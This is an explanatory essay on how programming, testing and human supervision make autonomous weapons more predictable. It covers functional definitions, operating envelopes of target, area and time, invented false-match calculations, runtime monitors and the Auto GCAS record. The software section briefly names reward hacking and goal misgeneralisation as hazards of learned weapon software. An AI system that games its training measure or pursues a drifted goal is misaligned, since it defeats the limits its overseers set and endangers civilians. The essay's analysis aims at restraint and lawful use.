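# Making autonomous weapons more predictable through programming, testing and human supervision

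## Why an autonomous weapon is hard to predict

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person activates it, uses sensors and software to select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and other projectiles. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. Much of the debate about these weapons therefore concerns their predictability, meaning how well people can say in advance what a weapon will do in given circumstances.

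### A definition by function

The most widely shared definitions are based on what a weapon does after activation. A typical one, in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, counts any weapon that can both select targets (search for, detect, identify and track them) and attack them without human intervention. US policy, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises, uses almost the same definition. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts that meets under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, clarifies that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Someone always sets these parameters, but they describe a kind of object, such as a radar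 that transmits in a certain pattern, and many objects may fit the description. The ICRC (2026) has since called the group's wording workable and asked states not to narrow it.

These definitions do not require artificial intelligence. Most existing autonomous weapons run on simple written rules, according to the ICRC's 2019 report. The report also cites a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition, and in another 50 the software only recognised possible targets and left the attack to a human operator.

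Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think the functional definition is too broad, since it includes landmines and, on a loose reading, even a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and posts propaganda at them. They keep its core but add that the system must be machine-based and that a broken autonomous weapon still counts as one. They are more critical of narrower definitions, especially one by Taddeo and Blanchard that requires a weapon to be able to change its own internal states. Such a weapon, they argue, could never pass the tests that the law requires, so the definition alone would settle the legal question. That seems overstated, since Taddeo and Blanchard treat a weapon's ability to rewrite its own rules as optional. For the question of prediction, though, a broad definition is useful because users of a landmine and users of a drone with a neural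 network lack some of the same information.

### Four weapons compared

With a remotely piloted armed drone, software may handle flight and navigation, but a person watches the video, picks the target and fires. Even if the operator misjudges the scene, it is clear which object they meant to hit.

A missile fired at a chosen target may guide itself for the whole flight. The US military classes such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous because a human selected the target before launch. The missile can miss, and someone can walk into the blast area during the flight, but the user chose the target, time and place at launch.

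In automatic mode, a warship's close-defence gun fires when its sensors detect an object that matches the profile of an incoming missile. The crew oversee the gun but do not approve each shot, because the missile arrives too fast. They cannot know which missile will come or when, but they know nearly everything else, since the gun is fixed to the ship and civilians are scarce on the open sea. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, described the risks in that setting as relatively limited in an AFP interview that appears in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*.

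Gisel was more worried about loitering weapons, which are a cross between a missile and a drone. One type flies over an area, searches for radar signals that match a stored signature, and dives onto the source. Its user knows the kind of target and roughly the area, but not which radar the weapon will find. The radar might be mounted on infrastructure that civilians also use.

Two terms describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With some border sentry guns, for example, the software identifies and selects a person as a target, but a soldier must authorise the shot. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as on the warship. By these definitions, a weapon with a human in the loop is not autonomous. American usage is a little looser, since it also counts the self-guiding missile as having a human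 in the loop, although nobody approves anything after launch.

### What the user does not know

The ICRC's central point follows from how the loitering weapon works. The user supplies a general target profile, and the weapon attacks when it detects an object that matches. The specific target, time and place therefore depend on the surroundings, and the user learns them afterwards or not at all. Even if the weapon is perfectly built and works as intended, its user cannot say beforehand which radar it will destroy or who will be standing beside it.

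How much the user does not know varies greatly. According to the ICRC, the unknowns grow as the task or environment becomes more complex and as the weapon operates for longer or over a larger area. A gun that guards one ship for ten minutes and a drone that searches a province for six hours are both autonomous weapons, but the gun has far fewer plausible targets, few enough for a commander to list on one page.

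The missing knowledge also matters legally, because international humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs war, requires attackers to forecast what an attack will do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out three requirements for each attack: the attacker must distinguish military objectives from civilians (distinction), must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain (proportionality), and must take feasible precautions beforehand. To satisfy distinction, a commander needs grounds to expect that whatever fits the target profile will be a military objective. To judge proportionality, the commander must estimate who will be near the target at the moment of the strike. In *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric* (2024), Spoljaric asked how a user could make that estimate without knowing what, where or when the weapon will strike. Precautions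 such as a warning or a delay are of little use if the commander doesn't know which neighbourhood to warn. Additional Protocol I, a treaty, goes further and, as Lundgren and Wood note, prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Anews reported in November 2026 that these rules already apply to autonomous weapons, whatever the UN talks on new rules produce.

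### Predictability, reliability and understandability

Predictability, reliability and understandability are different qualities, though people often use the words interchangeably. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a weapon will do. Reliability is how often the weapon performs its intended function under stated conditions. Understandability is how well people can grasp why a system does what it does. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines predictability and understandability together. It starts from the requirement that an AI system should do what people expect of it, for intelligible reasons. It then considers what level of each quality a given use requires and how that level could be assured.

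One of its findings, as Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) summarise it in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, is that neither quality is static and no universal scale measures them. Both depend partly on how well the operator can understand the system and where they use it. A manufacturer's statement that a weapon "is predictable" therefore means very little unless someone specifies to whom, where and under what conditions.

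The ICRC uses "predictability" in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome of activating the weapon in particular circumstances. Its example is the anti-personnel landmine. A good mine is highly reliable because it detonates every time enough weight presses on it, and it is predictable in the narrow sense because anyone can understand the mechanism. But it is unpredictable in the broad sense, because whoever lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when. This unpredictability had severe consequences for civilians, and states banned the weapon by treaty in 1997.

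Engineering standards of reliability were never sufficient for landmines, so a separate idea of predictability was needed earlier than Wallach (2016) held in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. Wallach argued that it became necessary only when computers grew autonomous enough to make those standards insufficient.

Conversely, an opaque system can have well-known odds of error. Suppose that a neural network sorts vehicles into tanks and everything else, and that nobody can trace how it reaches an answer. Testers show it many thousands of civilian vehicles of the kind it will meet in use, and it labels 1 in 1,000 of them as a tank. (The figures are invented.) This error is called a false match, which means that the weapon accepts an object as a target when it is not one. If the weapon then passes 500 civilian vehicles and the errors are independent, the chance of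 at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. A commander can plan with that figure without understanding the network, but cannot use it to predict which vehicle will be mistaken for a tank. The errors also may not be independent. If the network reacts to a feature that a whole fleet of lorries shares, the errors will cluster in one convoy.

Statistical knowledge of this kind is most useful where a person can still catch individual errors. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes an opaque recognition system that wrongly flags someone as a threat. A human reviews the footage, sees that the person is unarmed, and nothing further happens. If the same system, with the same error rate, were inside an autonomous weapon out of communication range, there might be nobody who could stop the mistaken attack.

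*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and that a focus on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. The first claim is fair, as the warship's gun shows. But keeping the range narrow requires someone to predict what the weapon will meet and keep it away from everything else. The criticism applies better to treaty language that requires "predictability" without specifying the conditions.

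### Where the uncertainty comes from

Uncertainty about how an autonomous weapon will behave comes from its software, its surroundings, the enemy and the user. These sources require different remedies, and some have no complete remedy.

**Software.** Engineers can read and check written rules, but they miss some errors. Wallach observes that companies often release software with thousands of known and unknown errors, and that each correction can change behaviour somewhere else. Software that learns from examples has no written rules to check. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) lists hazards specific to this kind of software, including reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training measure without doing the job its designers wanted, and goal misgeneralisation, where a system pursues an aim that matched the intended one in training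 but differs from it elsewhere. Design can still reduce unpredictability from software more than from any other source. Designers can use simple rules where they are enough, and they can stop a system from learning once testing ends. Wallach considers the second choice essential, because nobody can retest a system that never stops changing.

An autonomous weapon is hard to predict partly because of its surroundings. Smoke, snow, civilian traffic and half-destroyed buildings all alter what a sensor picks up. Spazian and colleagues list among the common data problems a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it encounters in use, which engineers call distribution shift. UNIDIR (2021) describes the resulting failures as "known unknowns" because people can be sure that some will occur but still be unable to anticipate them. The facts can also change after activation, as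 in Gisel's example of a combatant who gains legal protection by surrendering or being wounded before the weapon fires. Better sensors help somewhat, but no design makes a battlefield orderly, so most of the reduction in unpredictability has to come from choosing simpler places to use the weapon.

**Enemy.** An opponent, unlike the weather, adapts to a weapon. The ICRC warns that adversaries can trick or spoof systems built on machine learning, which makes past success a weaker guide to the next engagement. Designers can make deception harder and more expensive, but they cannot know what an enemy will try after watching the weapon at work. For that reason, the enemy may be the hardest of the four sources of unpredictability to address.

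An autonomous weapon's predictability also depends on its users, who choose the place, time and settings. Wallach's list of reasons why complex systems fail begins with human error and incompetence, and it includes misjudging how likely rare events are. Two crews with the same weapon can face different amounts of uncertainty if only one of them understands when it fails. Training and clear displays reduce this difference. Designers can go further by blocking activation outside the operating envelope, meaning the targets, places, times and conditions for which the weapon's use is approved, but a commander under pressure can still ask for a wider envelope.

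Sources of unpredictability also combine. Wallach uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "normal accident" for a disaster in which nobody does anything wrong, and Spazian and colleagues describe hidden interactions, within a system or between systems, that build into feedback loops. An inspector who checks the software, sensors and crew separately may miss a failure that occurs only when all three interact.

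Some uncertainty would remain even after flawless work on every source of it. The ICRC holds that all autonomous weapons will always be somewhat unpredictable, because their surroundings trigger them. A user who knew the exact target, time and place in advance would not need a weapon that searches. How much unpredictability one can safely accept is open to dispute. The ICRC doubts that anyone could use autonomous weapons lawfully outside the narrowest scenarios and the simplest environments. Spazian and colleagues report that weapons with constrained autonomy could be feasible and lawful for specific tasks under specific conditions. The two positions are closer than they sound, since both depend on how tight the constraints are and whether they hold.

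### The order of the work

Planners therefore start by limiting which targets the weapon may attack, in what area and for how long. Programmers then write those limits into the software so that they hold when nobody is watching. Testers check whether the weapon keeps to them and how often it errs. In use, a supervisor watches for whatever testing missed. Finally, someone with authority decides whether the remaining uncertainty about the weapon's behaviour is acceptable for the intended use.

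The limits programmed into a weapon determine how much testing has to cover, and supervisors have to deal with the errors that testing misses. A weapon confined to a patch of open sea for twenty minutes needs testing against ships, aircraft, birds and waves. One that may search a town all afternoon needs testing against everything a town contains, which no test programme will cover. Supervision cannot fill that gap, because a crew with a few seconds to react will catch only a few of the errors that reach them. When a test goes badly, the sensible response is usually to tighten the weapon's limits.

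## Limiting targets, area and time

Before anyone writes code, planners decide what the weapon may attack, where, for how long, how many times and who may be nearby. These limits form the operating envelope. For a loitering weapon, the envelope might allow attacks on one type of mobile radar, inside a marked rectangle of five square kilometres, for thirty minutes after launch, with at most two strikes, and only if observers have found no civilians there. An inspector can check each limit against the record of the mission. An order to attack "enemy vehicles in the eastern sector" is too vague to check this way, and two crews could interpret it differently.

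Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) sort such limits into three kinds in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. The first is controls on the weapon's settings (its targets, area, running time, effects and fail-safes), the second is controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out, and the third is human supervision. They tested combinations on fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and found that most missions need all three kinds but that no single mix suits every mission. When one kind is weak, planners need more of the others. For instance, if the enemy may jam the supervisor's radio link, planners should allow fewer types of target and add a fail-safe.

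Later lists of limits are similar. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN expert group (the CCW GGE on LAWS) concluded in 2023 that states should limit target types, duration and scope. The group's draft of December 2025 included the number of engagements. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is stricter and would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years working on an instrument whose legal status is undecided, so it is still open whether such limits will become binding law.

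The ICRC bases its limits on the commander's duty to judge beforehand whether every strike that might follow would be lawful, across the whole area and time in which the weapon operates. Commanders cannot make that judgment if the range of possible strikes is open-ended.

### What each limit achieves and costs

Planners choose a type of target and how narrowly to describe it. A target profile can combine heat, weight, speed, radio emissions and shape, and each added feature excludes some objects that resemble the target. Choosing distinctive targets therefore reduces the uncertainty that comes from the software.

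The type of target also affects how much uncertainty the surroundings create. Tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature, and their legal status seldom changes during a mission. Other objects are lawful targets only while someone uses them for military purposes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle looks the same before, during and after that use. People are even harder to assess, because their status can change within seconds, and someone laying down a rifle may look to a sensor like someone about to fire it.

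This limit makes the weapon less useful militarily. If an enemy moves its troops in ordinary pickup trucks, the weapon cannot be used against them. A weapon with a narrow target profile will also miss some real targets that are damaged, camouflaged or carrying unusual equipment.

Limiting the area in which a weapon operates reduces uncertainty from its surroundings, because a smaller area contains fewer objects that the weapon could mistake for a target and planners can study it more closely. They can fix the weapon in place, restrict its movement, or mark schools, hospitals and other places inside the boundary as off limits. The software then has to enforce the boundary. However, mobile targets can leave the area, and an enemy who works out where the boundary lies can stay outside it.

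**Time.** Boulanin and colleagues point out that the gap between activation and strike can last hours, days or months, and the planners' original information becomes less reliable throughout. A short running time reduces uncertainty about the surroundings and gives the enemy less opportunity to study the weapon and respond. A fail-safe can stop the weapon, destroy it or send it back when its time runs out. A Hague convention of 1907 already required some sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The drawback of a short running time is that the weapon cannot wait long for a target, so one with thirty minutes to search is of little use against a radar that transmits once a day.

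A cap on the number of strikes does little to prevent a first mistake, but it limits how many times a software error can be repeated. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a precedent. It exempts a weapon that scatters explosive submunitions from its ban only if, among other conditions, the weapon contains fewer than ten of them and each is designed to detect and attack a single object. A low cap is a poor fit for missile defence, because a gun that stopped after two interceptions might leave its ship exposed to a third missile. Planners can also choose a smaller warhead, which reduces harm to bystanders even when the weapon hits the right target.

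**Who is present.** The last limit is to use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or to try to keep civilians away. At sea and in the air, forces declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft by radio; on land, they put up barriers and signs. If this works, it removes much of the uncertainty about the surroundings, including the risk that a strike on the correct target kills a bystander. However, fences and warning signs around minefields did not protect civilians well enough to prevent the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. This limit also has the greatest military disadvantages of the five, because it rules out most towns and a public warning reveals the weapon's location to the enemy.

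### A worked example

Suppose that a weapon searches for a mobile missile launcher in an area with 2 civilian trucks per square kilometre. Each truck has a 1 per cent chance of a false match, independently of the others, and the weapon attacks whatever matches. (All the figures here are invented.)

If the weapon searches 50 square kilometres, it meets 100 trucks. The expected number of false matches is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The chance that it makes no false match among them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. If it searches 5 square kilometres, it meets 10 trucks. The expected number of false matches falls to 0.1, and the chance of at least one falls to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent.

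The smaller search is safer but may be less useful. If the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the 50 square kilometres, searching one tenth of the area gives one tenth of the chance of finding it. Even if the weapon never missed a launcher in its search area, it would still make an average of one false match for every launcher it found. Ten small searches in randomly chosen places carry the same risk as the large one. Cutting the area reduces the number of false matches per launcher found only if the planners have some reason to think the launcher is in the part they keep. An inspector should therefore ask why they chose this particular rectangle, as well as how big it is.

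Narrowing the target profile can reduce the risk of a false match without shrinking the search area. If a stricter description cuts the false-match rate to 0.1 per cent, the weapon can search all 50 square kilometres with about a 10 per cent chance of a false match, the same as in the smaller search. This works only if the stricter description still fits the launcher.

### What the sum leaves out

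The calculation assumes that every truck stands still. Suppose that 20 trucks an hour drive into the 5-square-kilometre area, and that the weapon examines each new arrival once. In half an hour it examines 20 trucks, including the 10 that were there at the start, and the chance of a false match is about 18 per cent. In six hours it examines 130, and the chance rises to about 73 per cent. Six hours over the small area is then riskier than a single pass over the large one. Near a busy road, a limit on area can therefore be almost useless without a limit on time.

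Errors can also occur together. Suppose the 100 trucks travel as ten convoys of ten identical vehicles, and the weapon accepts either every truck in a convoy or none of them. The expected number of false matches is still 1. The chance of any false match drops from 63 to about 10 per cent, but a false match now leads the weapon to attack all ten trucks in the convoy. A planner who reports only the average, or only the chance of an error, will miss this. The cap on strikes is most useful when errors occur together. A limit of one strike reduces the expected number of trucks attacked from 1 to about 0.1 in the convoy case, but only to 0.63 if the errors are independent.

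The 1 per cent rate may not hold either. Dust, low sun or a tarpaulin over the cargo could make a civilian truck look more like the launcher. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the chance of a false match among 10 trucks rises from about 10 to 40 per cent. Rates measured in one setting often do not apply in another, so a careful planner repeats the calculation with a much higher rate and checks whether the mission would still be acceptable.

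An average density can also mislead, because two trucks per square kilometre may mean empty fields and one crowded depot. If the chosen rectangle includes the depot and 40 trucks, the chance of a false match is about 33 per cent.

The calculation is still useful because it shows which numbers matter. A planning file cannot support any claim about risk unless it includes an estimate of how many civilian objects the weapon will meet. But the result is only as accurate as its inputs, and the comparison between the two searches is more reliable than the figure of 10 per cent.

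### Ship defence and a search near a town

A warship's automatic gun does well on nearly every term of the calculation. An incoming missile is small and fast and heads straight for the ship, which few civilian objects do. The gun's range is short, and the crew can switch it to automatic for the few minutes of an attack. Radio warnings can keep civilian aircraft and vessels away. If one airliner crosses the gun's range in that time, and the profile would wrongly accept 1 airliner in 10,000, the chance of a false match is 0.01 per cent. (This figure is invented too.)

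Even so, the crew cannot assume that the sea or the sky is empty. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner. An exclusion zone is useful only if civilians hear of it and can comply, and if the crew know who has not complied.

Near a town, the same terms raise the risk. Military trucks resemble civilian ones, and some are civilian trucks carrying soldiers. Traffic comes and goes all day. If there are 20 trucks per square kilometre instead of 2, a weapon searching 5 square kilometres encounters 100 of them, and the risk is again 63 per cent even though the planners have cut the area by nine tenths. Barriers are hard to maintain where people live and work. To approach the ship's level of risk, the planners would have to improve the target profile, the timing and the control of traffic together.

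According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and human operators supervise almost all of these weapons. Landmines are the main exception. A buyer can therefore learn very little from the safety record of ship-defence systems about a weapon that searches for vehicles, even if both come from the same manufacturer and share much of their software.

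### How an envelope goes wrong

The most basic fault is a target description that civilian objects also fit. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that targets a type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger, with one that targets utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers, even though fleeing civilians drive trucks of the same shape. Better recognition does not solve this, because the weapon recognises the truck correctly and the fault lies in the description. Tests that score the weapon on finding trucks will not reveal the fault. It comes to light only if someone lists every civilian object in the area that fits the description. The ICRC concludes that a commander who activates a weapon against troop carriers, when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, carries out an indiscriminate attack. The same applies to a commander who does not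 know what else might trigger it.

Envelopes also widen in use. A crew with a thirty-minute limit asks for an hour because the target appeared just as time ran out, and later asks for two. With the traffic in the example above, the chance of a false match in the small area rises from about 18 per cent to 26 and then 39. Each extension seems modest, and the crew can point to a clean record. But even at 18 per cent per mission, there is about a 37 per cent chance of five missions in a row without a false match, so a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. The warning sign is a series of extensions that are all justified by the first approval, with no new estimate of the risk. Something similar may be happening to the whole class of weapons. The ICRC sees militaries broadening both the types of target and the situations of use, as with loitering weapons, and fears that this will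 erode the limits that have kept earlier systems fairly safe.

An envelope can also be sound when the planners write it but wrong by the time of launch. Suppose a survey on Monday finds 2 trucks per square kilometre, and the weapon takes off on Wednesday, after shelling has driven people from a nearby village onto the road. At 10 trucks per square kilometre, the small search meets 50 trucks and has a 39 per cent chance of a false match, but the file still lists 10 trucks. The law requires attackers to keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. An inspector can check for this failure quite easily by comparing the time of the last observation with the time of launch, and by asking who had the authority to call off the mission if the gap was too long.

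### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

One objection is that these limits forbid autonomous weapons when they are most useful, when planners know less about where the targets are. If planners must know that a small area contains enemy launchers and hardly anything else, they almost know where the launchers are and could send an ordinary guided missile.

Boulanin and colleagues list two other reasons for wanting autonomy, which the objection leaves out. These are speed of action and the ability to keep operating where remote control is not viable. Neither requires a large area or a long search. The ship's gun is one of the most tightly confined autonomous weapons, and crews want it for its speed. A loitering weapon can also be useful inside a five-kilometre rectangle if the radar has moved since the last photograph and the enemy is jamming the link, because its operators know the area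 but not the radar's exact position.

Tight limits do rule out some uses. Militaries have a real need for long searches for launchers hidden in civilian traffic, but no envelope of the kind described here will permit them. In the worked example, such a search destroys on average one civilian truck for each launcher it finds. Where a remotely controlled weapon could do the job with less danger to civilians, the ICRC argues that the law may require the commander to use it instead. In such cases, the objection that autonomy has lost its purpose is correct, and the right response is to choose another weapon.

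At the 2019 workshop behind the SIPRI and ICRC study, some experts argued that more sophisticated weapons would need less control by their users, while others held that the law requires human judgement about each attack however good the technology becomes. Both groups accepted limits on the weapon's settings and environment as a minimum. Better technology could justify looser limits where the concern is recognition errors. If the false-match rate in the example fell to 1 in 10,000, the weapon could pass 100 trucks with only a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, and a wider area would be easier to justify. The case for looser limits is much weaker when a target's status depends on its use, since even a perfect image of a truck does not show that the army returned it to its owner an hour ago.

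## Writing limits into the software

Once a loitering weapon loses its radio link, only its own software can keep it within its operating envelope, so programmers have to turn each limit into a check that the software makes before every attack. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires a system to complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before it continues.

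### What "strict programming" can mean

"Strict programming" for autonomous weapons can mean any of five measures, and a weapon can have some without the others. The radar-hunting weapon from the last section, which is limited to five square kilometres, thirty minutes and two strikes, can illustrate all five.

Programmers can give the weapon a short list of permitted states, such as transit, search, attack and return, and specify every allowed move between them. The weapon moves from search to attack only if the signal matches the profile, the target is inside the boundary, and the weapon has time and strikes left. No move leads from transit to attack, so the weapon cannot attack a radar it passes on its way to the search area, even if the radar's signal matches. An inspector can draw all the states and moves on one page and trace each move to a line in the approved envelope.

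Programmers must also choose what the software does by default. It can hold fire unless every condition is true, or fire unless some condition forbids it. The two designs differ only when a reading is missing. If the navigation receiver fails, the software cannot determine whether the target is inside the boundary, so the first design holds fire and the second attacks. Holding fire by default reduces how often the weapon can fire. If it needs five readings, and each is available 95 per cent of the time independently of the others, all five are available only 77 per cent of the time. A crew that loses nearly a quarter of its chances to fire will ask for a looser rule, and engineers may then let the software reuse the last good reading when a new one is missing. Inspectors should look for this setting, because it lets the weapon fire without a current reading and so in effect reverses the default.

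The boundary is a line on a map that no strike may cross, and a separate worked example is given below. An expiry time is simpler, but it can fail too. If the weapon's clock restarts after a brief loss of power, a thirty-minute limit can stretch to fifty minutes. Nobody will notice unless someone compares the weapon's log with an independent record of the launch.

The last measure is the ban on learning after approval, which Wallach considers essential. Under the ban, any later change to the software is an update, which raises the question of whether to retest the system. The system's surroundings still change, however. A neural network that no longer learns produces the same output for the same image, but a camera over a battlefield never records exactly the same image twice.

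### Written rules and learned behaviour

Developers who want software to tell a missile launcher from an ordinary lorry might write rules that specify ranges for the vehicle's length, number of axles and engine heat. Anyone can read these rules, so if the software mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher, an engineer can find the range that was too wide and narrow it. But such rules work poorly on real images because the images vary so much. If a tarpaulin hides the axles or the engine has been off for an hour, a real launcher no longer fits the rules.

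If the developers use machine learning instead, they collect thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until it labels most of them correctly. The trained network usually handles variety better. However, it contains no written rule about axles, so when it accepts the tanker, the developers have no range to narrow. They can add pictures of tankers and train it again, but the new version may make different mistakes on other vehicles.

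Designers often combine a learned recogniser with written rules. The recogniser scores each object in the image, and the rules determine what the weapon may do next. For example, they might permit an attack only if the score exceeds 0.95, the object is inside the boundary, and the weapon has time and strikes remaining. People can then read the limits on an attack even though they cannot read how the recogniser produces its scores.

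The written rules can limit where and when the recogniser's mistakes matter, but they cannot correct them. If the network gives a civilian lorry a score of 0.99, the lorry passes the threshold for a launcher, and the log will record that the weapon followed every rule. A score of 0.95 does not mean that the network is right 95 per cent of the time, unless measurements have shown that it is. Raising the threshold usually reduces false matches, but it also makes the network miss more real launchers. An inspector who hears that a weapon is "rule-based" should therefore ask which of its inputs come from a learned component.

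### A runtime monitor, step by step

Engineers in aviation and robotics have a standard way to surround a complex program with a simple one. A runtime monitor is a small, separately checked program that watches a complex one in operation and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. It repeats the following steps many times a second:

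1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command, such as a turn.
2. The monitor predicts the state the vehicle would be in one time step later if it carried out that command.
3. If the predicted state is safe, the monitor passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it is not, the monitor passes on a command from a simple backup controller instead.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a one-line formula. The system carries out the desired command if the predicted state lies in the safe set, and the backup command otherwise. Most of the difficulty is in defining the safe set. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial whose lead author works for the US Air Force, use the example of a car heading for a wall. A car two feet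 from the wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet broken the rule "do not hit the wall", but no driver could stop it in time. A state is therefore safe only if the backup controller can still keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 30 metres per second, with braking of 10 metres per second squared, that is 45 metres, so a monitor that waits until the car is 40 metres away acts too late to prevent the crash.

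The backup controller is deliberately simple. *Certified Control* (2021) reports that the Boeing 777 runs a sophisticated flight controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits. Because the monitor does not depend on the main controller's inner workings, engineers can replace that controller without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues call this a major advantage for systems that learn, but add that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself, which a monitor should increase but cannot replace.

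In an autonomous weapon, the monitor would sit between the targeting software and the release of the weapon, and the backup command would usually be to hold fire. This is simpler than the fallback for an aircraft, which must still fly somewhere. Holding fire is less simple for a ship's gun, because an incoming missile will hit the ship if the gun doesn't fire. The monitor also has to make its last useful check while the weapon can still be stopped, because a loitering weapon in its final dive may no longer be able to turn away.

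Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which stay under the backup until they meet a set condition for release, from unlatched ones, which return control to the main controller as soon as the state is safe again. An unlatched weapon that rejects a lorry may look at it again a moment later, and 100 looks at one lorry could carry as much risk of a false match as single looks at 100 lorries. A latch that rules the lorry out after the first refusal removes the added risk from repeated looks.

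The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends monitors but warns that they add complexity and need checking themselves, and that finding the edge of the safe set and testing against it in real time is a significant challenge. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that earlier work on monitors focused on the safety of the vehicle itself, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It examines whether a command keeps the whole mission within its limits, including restricted regions and the remaining budget. A weapon's envelope consists largely of mission limits like these, and there is less experience with monitoring them.

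### The record of Auto GCAS

The strongest evidence that the pattern works in combat aircraft comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. Here the complex controller is the human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The software levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

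According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force magazine article, the system predicts the aircraft's path from its satellite position and altitude and compares that path with a stored digital map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and then returns control. In tests that ended in 2010, it performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure.

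Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into terrain, which the system is designed to prevent. Since late 2014, it has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, or 13 pilots and 12 aircraft according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two of its jet types.

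Whether some of these cases count as saves is a matter of judgement. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one as definite. In one disputed case, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft unaided. A count of saves also leaves out the times the system should have acted but did not. Still, the system has almost certainly saved several pilots' lives and has flown on hundreds of aircraft for years, which is much better evidence than a simulation.

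The designers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, the second that it not interfere, and the third that it prevent collisions. Pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting low-level flying, so it acts only when a crash is nearly certain and will miss some late or unusual crashes. The Research Laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this kind. A monitor on a weapon would need to put preventing a wrong strike ahead of not interfering, and its users would have to accept many needless refusals.

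### Why "avoid the ground" is easier than "avoid civilians"

Engineers can write "avoid the ground" as an inequality in which the aircraft's predicted height must always exceed the height of the terrain by a certain margin. Instruments or maps supply both heights. The terrain is stationary and undisguised. The software can use the laws of flight to predict the aircraft's path accurately for the next few seconds, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The F-22 version is simpler because it enforces a minimum altitude that the pilot sets beforehand.

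"Avoid civilians" cannot be written as an inequality like this. No sensor measures civilian status, which can change within seconds, and no database lists where every civilian is at any given moment. An enemy also has reasons to make soldiers look like civilians. Programmers therefore use substitutes that software can check, such as a minimum distance from listed schools and hospitals, a ban on attacks in built-up areas, or a limit on the size of the warhead. These substitutes are useful, but an attack with a small warhead on a civilian in an empty field could satisfy all of them.

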